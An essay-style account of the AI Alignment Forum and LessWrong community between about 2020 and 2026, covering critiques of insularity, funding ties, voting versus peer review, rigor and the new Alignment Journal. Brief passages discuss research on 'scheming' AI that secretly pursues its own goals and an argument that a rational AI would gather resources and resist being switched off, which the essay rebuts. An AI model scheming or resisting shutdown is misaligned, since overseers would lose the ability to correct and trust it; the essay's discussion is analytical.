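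### The community as a culture

Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues made the broadest version of this criticism in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community," a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how this community sustains itself. CITP, the Princeton center where Ahmed presented the research, lists four areas they studied: online community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A newcomer who read the Forum, entered the contest on eliciting latent knowledge and wrote up some research would have taken part in three of the four.

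Ahmed and colleagues mainly argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The contest fits this well, since the Alignment Research Center chose the problem, judged the answers and hoped to hire some of the people who gave them. To show what forums do, Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer-science student who joins a reading group, finds online debates about the future of AI and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the community's forums, and eventually realizes that this community has shaped most of their career.

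The student is a composite, and the article does not estimate how many real people resemble them. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in detail and largely left out parallel ones, such as researchers in AI ethics. Their account can therefore show how forums, prizes and jobs fit together, but not whether AI safety was more closed than other young fields. It also treats several overlapping groups as one, which makes disagreements between them harder to see.

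In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed explained how the project began. As a graduate student at Berkeley she had noticed a tightly clustered group at AI events, and in 2022 she wanted to know what would happen when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding it heavily. His foundation paid some computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching, and she thought some had taken the money without asking what the funder wanted to promote. When a philosopher asked her whether the community usually disclosed such ties, Ahmed said that it did the opposite, and that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down links with effective altruism. She did not tell Hendrix which forums these were or how common the advice was.

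The special issue containing the article also had a rather closed review process. Its editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were proving hard to publish, partly because earlier reviewers had found them too negative, and that the contributors had then reviewed one another's work. The LessWrong team had built the Forum for a similar reason, to give researchers a place where the people judging their work took its subject seriously. The closed review does not make the article wrong, but in both arrangements reviewers may share an author's blind spots.

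### Who got in

Membership of the Forum was closed to almost everyone, and the team turned down Peter Hase, for example. Critics who call the Forum insular still often cite this restriction. Celia Ford does so in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, and notes that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. She does not mention that non-members could get individual posts onto the Forum. By 2021, most contributors' work had got there this way.

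Informal admission may have mattered more. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because a stranger was "literally a random person from the internet" whom he had to vet. LessWrong reduced this problem slightly, because a stranger with two years of posts and comments was easier to assess than one with only a CV. It could do little for people who did not know the site existed or did not like what they found there.

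### Whom the authors read

Nobody seems to have counted how often Forum posts cite research from outside the field, but the introductory sequences drew on it. *Embedded Agency* starts from Hutter's AIXI, an academic model, and *Value Learning* deals with the problem of inferring goals from behavior, which university researchers had studied for years. *Some AI research areas*, a long post on the EA Forum, scored areas of mainstream research for their usefulness to existential safety (the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity). It gave low scores both to work on making models robust to unfamiliar data (1 out of 10) and to agent foundations, the Forum's favorite subject (3 out of 10).

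How much did authors stand to lose by ignoring universities? Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate the amount of relevant work being done by academics who did not think of themselves as working on alignment. On one side were researchers associated with effective altruism, a category that included DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety teams and a few university centers. One rough guide to their number was the Forum itself, where 94 people had posted since late 2018, 37 of whom Leech knew to be full-time. On the other side were between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. Leech estimated the relevant share of their work as

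*SR* = *C* · *CS* · *SL* + *S* · *SL*,

where *C* is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable and *S* the share that makes present systems safer. *CS* is the part of the capabilities work that also helps with present safety, and *SL* is the part of present safety work that also helps with the long-term problem.

As an invented example, suppose *C* is 90 percent, *S* 5 percent, *CS* 5 percent and *SL* 10 percent. Then *SR* is 0.95 percent, or the equivalent of 855 people among 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that such incidental work was 80 percent less useful than work aimed directly at alignment, which reduces the 855 to the equivalent of 171 dedicated researchers. Leech was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in any particular figure, and disclosed a conflict of interest as a PhD student.

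Buck Shlegeris gave the estimate about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right. He thought that alignment needed focused attention, that people with other aims would rarely help with the core problems, and that the dedicated group was producing about 70 percent of the value. With the invented numbers above, a 70 percent share would require a discount of 95 percent instead of 80. Shlegeris also noted that *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* lists nine useful academic results from two decades, along with two from the dedicated group in 2019 alone that Leech considered more significant. Another reader compared the argument to claiming that animal welfare isn't neglected, since so many academics study animals. More careful counting will not settle the disagreement, because it is about how much the intention behind research matters.

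Even bibliographies meant to cover the whole subject could miss academic work. One reader of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* asked why it left out papers by Zico Kolter's group on proving that a model will behave correctly, when it included similar work by people closer to the community. Another thought it favored safety organizations, especially small ones. Someone who used such a list to measure the field would find most of the work happening inside the community, partly because of how the compilers had searched.

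More seriously, Ford reports that researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, complained to or about newcomers to interpretability who did not engage with the established conferences and so tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" known methods. The logit lens is a possible early example, since a paper on BERT had used nearly the same technique months before nostalgebraist's post. Transformer does not report how often this happened, and researchers in large academic fields also repeat one another's work. But a newcomer who had learned interpretability mainly from LessWrong was at greater risk of repeating old work, because the people most likely to recognize it were not reading the site.

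Academic research also neglected the Forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed research and acknowledges that it therefore misses LessWrong and the Forum, which it calls central platforms for certain communities. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found only 28, fewer than five a year, on controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risks. Authors therefore had very little peer-reviewed work to cite on models that deceive their developers, and the Forum was one of the few places with a literature on the subject. The count cannot show whether conferences rejected such papers or hardly anyone submitted them.

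### Whether outsiders could follow

Vael Gates, who had interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers, and Collin Burns tested how people outside the community responded to introductory material on AI safety. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports a pilot with 28 people, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. Participants rated eight readings or talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative.

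Jacob Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI* did best overall. A talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to language researchers came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment was sixth. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which both argue at some length that advanced AI could be catastrophic, came last. Gates and Burns thought the three lowest-ranked pieces were great, and had heard the same from others in effective altruism. The researchers disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to see experimental evidence and hear from other AI researchers.

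Gates and Burns's results may not show that the community was bad at explaining itself. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly discusses AI risk until its last post, so an article on another subject might have won. Several LessWrong readers made similar points, and one suspected that the researchers objected to the claims and would have disliked them in any wording. Gates and Burns had not asked whether a reading changed anyone's mind. Another reader proposed swapping the authors' names, because people may call an argument "speculative" when a stranger makes it and "insightful" when a famous colleague does. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but did not expect to have the money or the access to researchers to test this.

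The pilot also used short pieces that Gates and Burns had chosen largely because they suited machine-learning researchers. An ordinary Forum post, full of terms such as "mesa-optimizer" and links to earlier posts, would presumably have appealed to them less. The Forum's reading list for beginners opened with *Embedded Agency*, which is much more philosophical than anything these 28 people preferred.

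In the discussion under *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, most readers treated outsiders as people to persuade. One suggested starting with uncontroversial arguments and letting researchers work out the implications. This alarmed another reader, who wanted the community to choose arguments for their truth rather than their persuasiveness. Only one person proposed paying a panel of machine-learning researchers to look for flaws in the community's own arguments. Gates thought something like this might already exist informally and did not see it as a major need. The *AI Risk Discussions website*, which Gates and others built from 97 interviews, presented common objections from researchers alongside replies, and its list of recommended readings was based on the study's results.

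### Krueger's case for writing papers

In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger, an academic who had worked on alignment for years, argued for writing some of the posts differently so that outsiders could read them more easily. He was addressing people who worked neither at universities nor at the companies building large models, a group that included much of the Forum and LessWrong. He had told some of them to write up their research for machine-learning conferences. Transformer repeats the three reasons he heard for not doing so: the people they wanted to talk to were already working with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

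Krueger thought that researchers who gave the first reason for not publishing were overlooking everyone they had not met. Some of those people might have valuable expertise, and more of them were becoming interested as AI improved. For the second, he suggested that the researchers learn or hire help. The third seemed to him like a problem of incentives, so he proposed making their funding depend on work that outsiders could read. He also suspected that not publishing protected them from competition, because anyone interested in the work had to come to them, and more skilled researchers were less likely to arrive and show that it was wrong.

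Krueger had little evidence. He described the dialogue as a stylized account of a few conversations, whereas Ford makes the stronger claim that researchers "tend to" give these reasons. Commenters also objected to his description of a moat. One replied that forum posts were free and public, while journals often charge for access and use more cryptic prose. Another thought that people were telling the truth about finding academic formatting tedious, and might be exaggerating how much work it took because they disliked it. Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of people's behavior, not accusing anyone of planning it.

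The alignment researcher who worked on neuroscience, and who had already objected to the work conference papers required, thought the community might be putting too much effort into reaching outsiders, at least at the margin. The researcher argued that alignment researchers in computer-science departments already did this all the time, and that interested outsiders could learn the jargon. The researcher compared alignment to climate modeling, where we want specialists to spend most of their time improving the models with other specialists, in their own technical language, while other people write the popular books.

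The comparison leaves out an important fact, which is that climate modelers also publish in journals where scientists outside their immediate circle can check the work. David Manheim wrote that people working on alignment can easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly recognize the work as a repetition of something they had not read. If he was right, writing for outsiders also helped researchers find out whether their work was any good, so part of the time it took was time spent on research. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that papers force authors to be concrete, and that vague problems may be keeping away extraordinary researchers who already think the subject is important.

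A sympathetic outsider commented on Krueger's post that it was "super-frustrating" to watch people in the community talk mainly to each other and reinvent things that already existed. Someone else noticed that neither of the two people who agreed with Krueger lived in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Funders, employers and friends

The overlap between roles is the easiest part of the criticism to document for 2020 to 2022. Habryka ran LessWrong while helping to manage the Long-Term Future Fund, Hubinger did research while evaluating grant applications, and Karnofsky, a grantmaker, sat on the board of the organization that judged the contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra, who co-wrote the report behind that contest, and also funded the organization that ran the two sites. These ties were public, and several of the people involved pointed out their own conflicts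 of interest.

Much of the funding came from one source. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a "one-donor field" until around 2023, when government money overtook philanthropy. An applicant rejected in 2021 could try several funds, as Byrnes did, but the grantmakers often knew one another and had read the same posts.

Ford found a similar pattern in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI, and safety researchers in the Bay Area typically had close friends or partners in nearby offices and at the AI companies. She disclosed that Coefficient Giving was also the main funder of Transformer. Her sources generally believed people handled these ties in good faith, but she worried that people in such a bubble could mistake groupthink for truth and let a few ideas set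 the field's priorities.

Her main example is interpretability. Dan Hendrycks called the enthusiasm for one version of it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. The available figures only partly support him. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, interpretability has received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Grants of that size can hardly have created the enthusiasm, but the figure would not capture salaries at AI companies or the influence of admired researchers on what beginners chose to study.

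Ford also cites researchers who compared work on "scheming" AI systems, which secretly pursue their own goals, with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the scheming papers. These authors already expected very powerful AI soon, so they might read too much into ambiguous behavior. Conventional publishing does not necessarily bring in outside checks either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. One person coded all the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

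### The case for the defense

The Forum was very open compared with private conversation. In 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety* used interviews to record the views of 17 experts, because many of their ideas existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" at AI companies and shared offices. Forum posts, by contrast, were free for anyone to read online. Outsiders could at least find out what Christiano believed and, if they thought he was wrong, say so on LessWrong. The companies became less open over the same years. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large group of policy, legal and communications staff combed through papers for anything unflattering.

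The sites also published criticism of themselves. Hase's complaint and Krueger's essay both appeared there, and MIRI released long arguments in which its founder's views came under sustained criticism. But critics did not always get a substantive response. When someone posted the abstract of Ahmed and colleagues' article on LessWrong, the few comments were mostly about how hard the long paragraphs were to read.

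Slow review was another reason to avoid conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, by then head of the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences took about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. His argument is more persuasive for experiments on the newest models in 2025 than for a post on decision theory in 2020. But machine-learning researchers in general had stopped waiting for reviewers, and usually saw important papers on Twitter before the conference.

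The best excuse for the forum's insularity up to 2022 is that many academics did not want the work. Krueger recalled that most of them had dismissed alignment as "very fringe." Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Hase had heard that candidates for professorships avoided the subject in job talks. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), the field had no independent conference, though workshops on AI safety had become a regular part of the large AI conferences. Authors could therefore meet skeptical colleagues, but they had few venues that would accept a long conceptual argument as research. The hostility was also self-reinforcing, because academics who saw only informal posts had more reason to dismiss the field, and expecting that dismissal gave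 researchers less reason to write anything else.

Some of Ford's readers defended the bubble itself. One argued that every fast-moving field has one, and contrasted Newton, Leibniz, Einstein and von Neumann favorably with modern academics. Einstein and von Neumann are odd examples, since both held professorships and published in journals. Others replied that the article ignored recent changes. According to readers of Transformer, most participants in MATS, the mentorship program formerly called SERI MATS, now published at major conferences, and the British government's AI Security Institute had drawn so many academics to a £15 million grant program that it could fund only half the projects it wanted. One reader doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be any less insular, but nobody appears to have made that comparison.

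These replies are mostly about 2025. The reader who called the criticism "a few years out of date" also conceded that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, safety programs had recruited heavily among rationalists and effective altruists, because most people interested in the subject belonged to those groups.

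## The criticism that its rigor was uneven

David Krueger wanted alignment researchers to write for academics, but he thought some of the best-known arguments on LessWrong would not hold up if written that way. He explained why in the comments under a post he wrote about a year after becoming an assistant professor at Cambridge. In the post, he argued that universities would accept work on unfashionable subjects if it was technically rigorous. He also thought that researchers without such standards would find it much harder to tell whether they were making progress.

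One commenter strongly agreed. People had often told this commenter that certain subjects were impossible to publish on. In the commenter's experience this was rarely true, though authors did have to work harder to explain and justify their claims. The commenter wanted more rigor on the AI Alignment Forum in particular, and thought that when a disagreement had gone on for years, it was usually better to define the terms formally or run an experiment than to keep offering opinions.

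### Rigor and clarity

Krueger mostly used "rigor" to mean formal definitions and proofs, or experiments that researchers had described, carried out and interpreted well. Another commenter replied that the two sites should ask for clarity instead. Rigor often brings clarity, but the commenter warned against rewarding it as a stand-in for clarity. Krueger doubted that people could be very clear about many subjects without definitions or experiments. His example was "optimization," which people argued about without saying exactly what would count as optimization.

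A third person had read many clear, well-argued books in other fields that contained no proofs or experiments. This person thought clear conceptual writing was simply hard, and that many people attempting it in alignment had little practice because they came from fields that relied on proofs and experiments. If so, an engineer or mathematician who started writing conceptual posts gave up familiar ways of catching mistakes before learning new ones.

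The commenter who had asked for more rigor suggested, as a rule of thumb, that someone introducing a very new idea can be informal, because the purpose is to find out whether it is promising and where it confuses people. In the commenter's view, definitions become necessary once there is a large literature in which everyone seems to be talking past one another. The commenter thought much of the writing on mesa-optimization, the possibility that a trained model will itself search for ways to reach a goal, had already reached that point. Krueger thought part of the problem was that the community had grown beyond a few people in continuous conversation, who could manage without much formality.

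### The assumption about rational agents

Krueger's most serious charge was that LessWrong had historically endorsed arguments that were "basically just wrong" because they depended on unstated assumptions. His example was the assumption that AIs will be "rational agents." He did not spell the argument out, but a common version goes like this:

1. An agent whose preferences go round in a circle will pay for one swap after another and end up where it started, with less money.
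2. A very capable AI will not let people exploit it like this.
3. It will therefore act as if it were maximizing expected utility.
4. It will therefore pursue some goal in the world, gather resources and resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

The coherence theorems that Adam Khoja explained in his distillation support something like the third step, given the assumptions he listed. The fourth step does not follow. Consider a robot whose program makes it turn on the spot and do nothing else. Let *h* be a complete history of the robot and its surroundings, and define

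*u*(*h*) = 1 if every action the robot takes in *h* is the one its program chooses, and 0 otherwise.

The robot maximizes *u* perfectly, but it has no use for money. It also won't resist being switched off, because it can't take a wrong action once it is off. A similar function exists for any program, so "it maximizes expected utility" predicts nothing unless we specify what the utility may depend on. The argument needs the extra assumption that the AI has preferences about the state of the world.

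Krueger was right about this example. It also supports his view that definitions matter, because the gap is easy to miss until one writes *u* down. He added that many such arguments pointed at important intuitions and that formal work could rescue them. Here, someone could argue that developers will train systems to achieve results in the world and that this training will produce the right kind of utility function. Experiments could test that claim about training.

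But "endorsed" is too sweeping, because Khoja's warning about the theorems and Rohin Shah's discussion of fixed goals were both on the sites. A newcomer who met the argument in another post might still never come across them.

Krueger said that machine-learning researchers looked at arguments like this and placed LessWrong at the peak of "mount stupid," where people know a little and are most confident. A reader pointed out that the Dunning–Kruger research usually cited for this peak does not claim to have found one, and Krueger welcomed the correction. The commenter who had defended clarity was less worried about looking foolish. This commenter thought a group could reasonably sketch ideas together before stating every assumption, as long as everyone knew they were sketching, and that the sites could do better at making that clear.

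### What votes measure

Readers had a few signs of a post's quality. A member or administrator had to approve anything an outsider published on the Forum, votes gave every post a score, and comments might point out mistakes. LessWrong also ran a yearly review of older posts. The LessWrong team's guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, described the "distributed rating of quality" on a forum as a kind of "peer review." In a 2018 statement quoted by the EA Forum, the founders had claimed that an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive" peer review than a conference or journal.

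The rating is a weighted sum. Votes from users with more karma count for more, and users can cast a strong vote instead of an ordinary one. A post's score is

Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of voter *i*. Suppose that an ordinary vote from a new user has a weight of 1 and a strong vote from an established user has a weight of 8. (These weights and the votes below are invented.) An entertaining forecast with a hidden error and a correct but difficult proof might then do as follows.

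| | Forecast with an error | Correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| Strong upvotes from established users | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary upvotes | 6 | 12 |
| Ordinary downvotes from readers who found the error | 5 | 0 |
| Score if every vote counted 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Weighted score | 33 | 12 |

The proof scores higher if every vote counts equally, but the forecast scores much higher when votes are weighted. Weighting would have helped if the four established users had noticed the error, since their strong downvotes would have lowered the forecast's score to −31. Weighting therefore works well when users with a lot of karma read more carefully than others. But they earned that karma by writing things that readers liked, and being right is only part of why readers like a post. Even unweighted scores favor posts with many readers, because they are sums rather than averages. Eight more casual upvotes would have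 put the forecast ahead without weighting.

Comments can correct a misleading score, but only if somebody writes them. A task-by-task comparison shows how much peer review differs from votes and comments.

| Task | Peer review | Votes and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Finding readers | An editor or organizer assigns experts | Anyone interested may read |
| Checking the work | Reviewers are expected to read all of it and write a report | A vote takes a click, and nobody has to comment |
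| Timing | Before publication, often over several months | From the day of publication, with no end date |
| Getting the author to respond | The author usually has to, or risks rejection | The author may ignore criticism |
| Informing later readers | They see that the paper got in, but often not the reports | They see the score and the whole discussion |

The forum was faster and more open, as its founders had claimed, but it was not reliably more comprehensive, because a post could collect many votes without anyone reading it carefully. In one of the later reassessments on the AI Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)* page, a reviewer described leaving a mildly critical comment on a post when it came out. The reviewer had not engaged much with the post's idea at the time and was surprised that the comment had become the top-voted one.

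### Three volunteers try peer review

In February 2021, the independent researcher Adam Shimi admitted in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* that he did not know how to write a good review of a technical post. Like many people, he mostly commented on posts close to his own research or used them as a starting point for his own ideas. He had seen careful peer review improve research dramatically in more established fields. He, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret planned to review a range of posts in depth and ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful. They hoped to produce guidelines for an official review process. The project was unofficial, but members of the LessWrong team supported it.

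The replies show that people wanted more feedback than they were getting. Charlie Steiner offered a post that had never received any. Gordon Seidoh Worley offered a summary of a paper he had published, and could not tell whether readers had ignored its method because they disagreed or because they found it obvious. Another author had co-written a post explaining why quantum computing was not a promising approach to alignment, and several people then asked why the author thought it was promising. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about AI forecasting, recommended starting with the posts that had the most karma because he thought it was especially important to find the flaws in work that people liked.

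John Wentworth suggested five of his own posts. He thought most work on the sites was exploratory and needed readers who would tolerate missing details. But he also thought that an author who was confident about a result should be able to invite attacks on it, and that readers should trust a post more if it survived. Shimi had a similar idea, an optional review for polished work, with a label to show that it had taken place.

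### A review that needed correcting

The three reviewers began with Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, from 1 March 2021. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so the title refers to a trillionfold increase in computing power. Kokotajlo described five systems that people might build with that much power and existing methods. One would play every game in a large online store and language games across the whole internet. Another would rerun evolution in simulation. He was responding to Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the world, might arrive. Cotra gave a 50 percent chance that 12 more OOMs would be enough to build it, given what people knew in 2020. Kokotajlo thought his examples justified a higher figure, and therefore an earlier date.

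Shimi wrote *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* on behalf of all three reviewers. They found the scenarios worrying and the post well written, but thought too much of its supporting argument was in the works it cited. Their main criticism was that Kokotajlo's conclusion depended on people getting 12 more orders of magnitude of compute soon, an assumption he had not defended. They acknowledged that none of them had studied Cotra's report in full.

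Kokotajlo thanked them and said he was honored, but he had "one big objection." His argument did not assume that people would get 12 more OOMs soon, and he did not believe they would. He was using an imaginary increase to draw a conclusion about a smaller, realistic one. Let *N* be the number of extra OOMs that transformative AI requires. If his examples raise the probability that *N* is at most 12 from 50 to 80 percent, and the smaller values of *N* keep their relative probabilities, then

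P(*N* ≤ 6) after = P(*N* ≤ 6) before × 0.8 / 0.5.

Someone who had given six orders of magnitude a 15 percent chance of being enough should now give them 24 percent. Kokotajlo calculated that moving from 50 to 80 percent in this way, with the rest of Cotra's framework unchanged, would put the median arrival date in the late 2030s.

Shimi reread the post and found that he had misread "by" as "at." Kokotajlo had written that most of the probability should lie "by" the 12-OOM mark, meaning at or below it. Shimi agreed that the reviewers had misunderstood parts of the argument, but he still did not accept the argument. He asked why an explanation of how to do a job with a trillion dollars should make anyone more confident of doing it with a million.

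Another commenter made the doubt more precise with an example. A player tosses two coins and scores 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails. The probabilities are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If the player then learns that the second coin was heads, a score of 3 is ruled out, and Kokotajlo's method would scale up the remaining probabilities to 67 and 33 percent. But the tosses are independent, so the right answer is 50 and 50. The method fails because learning that the second coin was heads also rules out half of the ways to score 1.

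By this point the discussion had exposed an unstated assumption of the kind Krueger complained about, though not the one in the review. Scaling up is correct only if the new evidence bears equally on all the remaining possibilities. The commenter thought it did not, and that the chance for six OOMs should rise by less than the formula implied. Kokotajlo understood the objection but thought the effect of scaling up current methods would be spread over many OOMs, including the first few. They had identified their disagreement without resolving it, and a reader could learn more from the discussion than from the review that prompted it.

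Shimi conceded the misreading in the comments on *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, but the review itself still contains the mistaken claim. The same misunderstanding came up during LessWrong's yearly review in early 2023, almost two years after the original post. Kokotajlo and Shimi had both corrected it by then, and a member of the LessWrong team agreed that the reviewers had not described Kokotajlo's argument fairly.

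### Why there were only two reviews

The second review, published in June 2021, covered Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*. Demski wanted machines to learn norms from feedback that they could never fully trust, much as people learn a language though no one can state all its rules. Writing for the group, Perret said that language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction follow different norms, which made it an awkward example. The reviewers also wanted the technical last section in a separate post, and noted that Demski had not argued in this post that his requirements were critical for safety, though he had in a later one. This was the kind of detailed, practical advice a supervisor might give on a draft, but it came after publication.

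No third review seems to have followed, and the volunteers apparently never explained why. Shimi, Collman and Perret wrote in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* that they wanted a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like, but two examples could not settle much. Each review took the time of three people, none of whom had to do it. One Forum author had argued that feedback would be consistent only if giving it was at least slightly an obligation, as it is for conference reviewers.

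Another reader worried that public reviews would make some authors too uncomfortable to publish. The reply was that anyone who publishes on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, but that telling authors beforehand would be sensible. The reviewers had more or less done this for the first two reviews.

### The yearly review

In LessWrong's yearly review, readers judge posts again after the initial excitement has passed. They first cast non-binding votes to show which posts deserve attention, then write reviews, and then hold a final vote. The review of posts from 2021 ended in early 2023, about two years after the posts from January 2021 were published.

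For that round, a member of the LessWrong team suggested in *Review AI Alignment posts* that researchers use the process to try out peer review for alignment. Many people in the field had said they wanted more reviewing. The team member had hesitated to create anything official, partly because researchers did not share standards of quality. Readers had nominated 88 alignment posts, and the team member expected people to read the leading ones for years and perhaps build new research on them.

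The proposal had named Shah as someone interested in better reviewing, but he was doubtful. He had often complained that alignment posts were conceptually confused or stated claims without arguing for them. But reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he did not expect them to. He predicted that they would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing. He wanted them to check the details, so that he could tell how much to trust the evidence.

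Someone objected that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the author's, not fewer. Shah accepted the point but kept his prediction. He thought commenters on the two sites were not very good at engaging with details, and that most knew too little machine learning to judge a technical paper. Another reader felt that discussions there dealt far more with the importance of research than with its methods, and Shah said academic reviewers usually did the opposite.

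Experts reviewed one another's work, but much of that review was private. Shah gave authors private feedback, usually on papers, and guessed that public feedback would take about ten times as much work because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. Authors he knew could benefit from this private feedback, but strangers reading the finished work could not tell whether anyone had checked it.

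A member of the team answered that individual reviews were useful even if few people wrote them, and that readers would benefit from knowing which popular posts were controversial. The same person thought detailed checks might be most useful soon after publication, and judgments of a post's importance two years later. That seems right, and it limits how much the yearly review could improve rigor. By the time reviewers examined an argument from early 2021, newcomers had been learning from it for most of the period when the forum was their main source.

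### Unfinished ideas and the faults of conferences

Much of this criticism would be unfair to posts that were meant to be rough. Wentworth's request for tolerance was reasonable, since researchers need somewhere to discuss an idea before they know whether it works. One of Krueger's commenters added that people can see the progress that fields with strict standards have made, but not the progress they missed by neglecting speculative work. The commenter suggested a compromise, such as requiring half of a researcher's publications to be rigorous. Readers would then need a way to distinguish the rigorous publications from the rest, which karma does not provide.

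Conferences had problems besides slow review. Alignment researchers complained that many reviews showed little effort and that few reviewers knew the subject, so authors got criticism of side issues. Even the commenter who had asked for more rigor thought that computer scientists were too dismissive of speculative work, and wrote that machine learning reviewers wanted new algorithms and undervalued careful studies of how existing systems fail.

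*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* gives *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Logical Induction* as examples of research that was hard to sell to ordinary venues. Reviews from a big conference that accepted an alignment paper would probably be useful, but they were unlikely to focus on what alignment researchers cared about. The paper also warns that authors who published only on arXiv or the Forum could find it really hard to get deep feedback. The faults of conferences were a good reason to publish on the Forum, but they don't show that the Forum's own checks worked.

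### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 a group led by Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for work that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine-learning conference. The founders acknowledged that forums were extremely fast and that a few papers there attracted deep scrutiny. But they called the feedback "extremely uneven and illegible" and wrote that all but the most popular work often received no deep expert review. Steiner and Worley had reported something similar in 2021.

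The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers and credit them by name, which gives them a reason to do work that Shimi's group did without pay. Reviewers will write a short guide to each accepted paper, covering its intended readers, contribution and weaknesses. Language models will help flag errors and check reviewers' comments against the paper. The founders admitted that the journal could fail by wasting researchers' time or becoming a bottleneck for people chasing status, and they promised to publish figures on its speed and authors' satisfaction.

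By early September 2026 the journal had eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy, formerly a research associate at MIRI, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. Paul Christiano was an adviser. The journal had philanthropic funding for its first year. The editors were inviting authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

The Alignment Journal's standards partly satisfy both sides of the argument under Krueger's post. The journal welcomes theorems and formal frameworks, but also "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong." The usual argument about rational agents would probably fail that test until its author said what the utility function could depend on. When a reader asked whether the journal would accept very abstract philosophy, the founders were still discussing it. The scope they later published includes moral philosophy.

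The editors would reject many posts of the kind that newcomers wrote between 2020 and 2022 without sending them to a reviewer. They will not accept agenda essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, surveys without deep synthesis, or interpretability results that only describe what somebody found in a model. The last rule might have excluded the logit lens. Authors must normally have a preprint on arXiv or a similar server before they submit, and arXiv rejected Neel Nanda's work on grokking twice.
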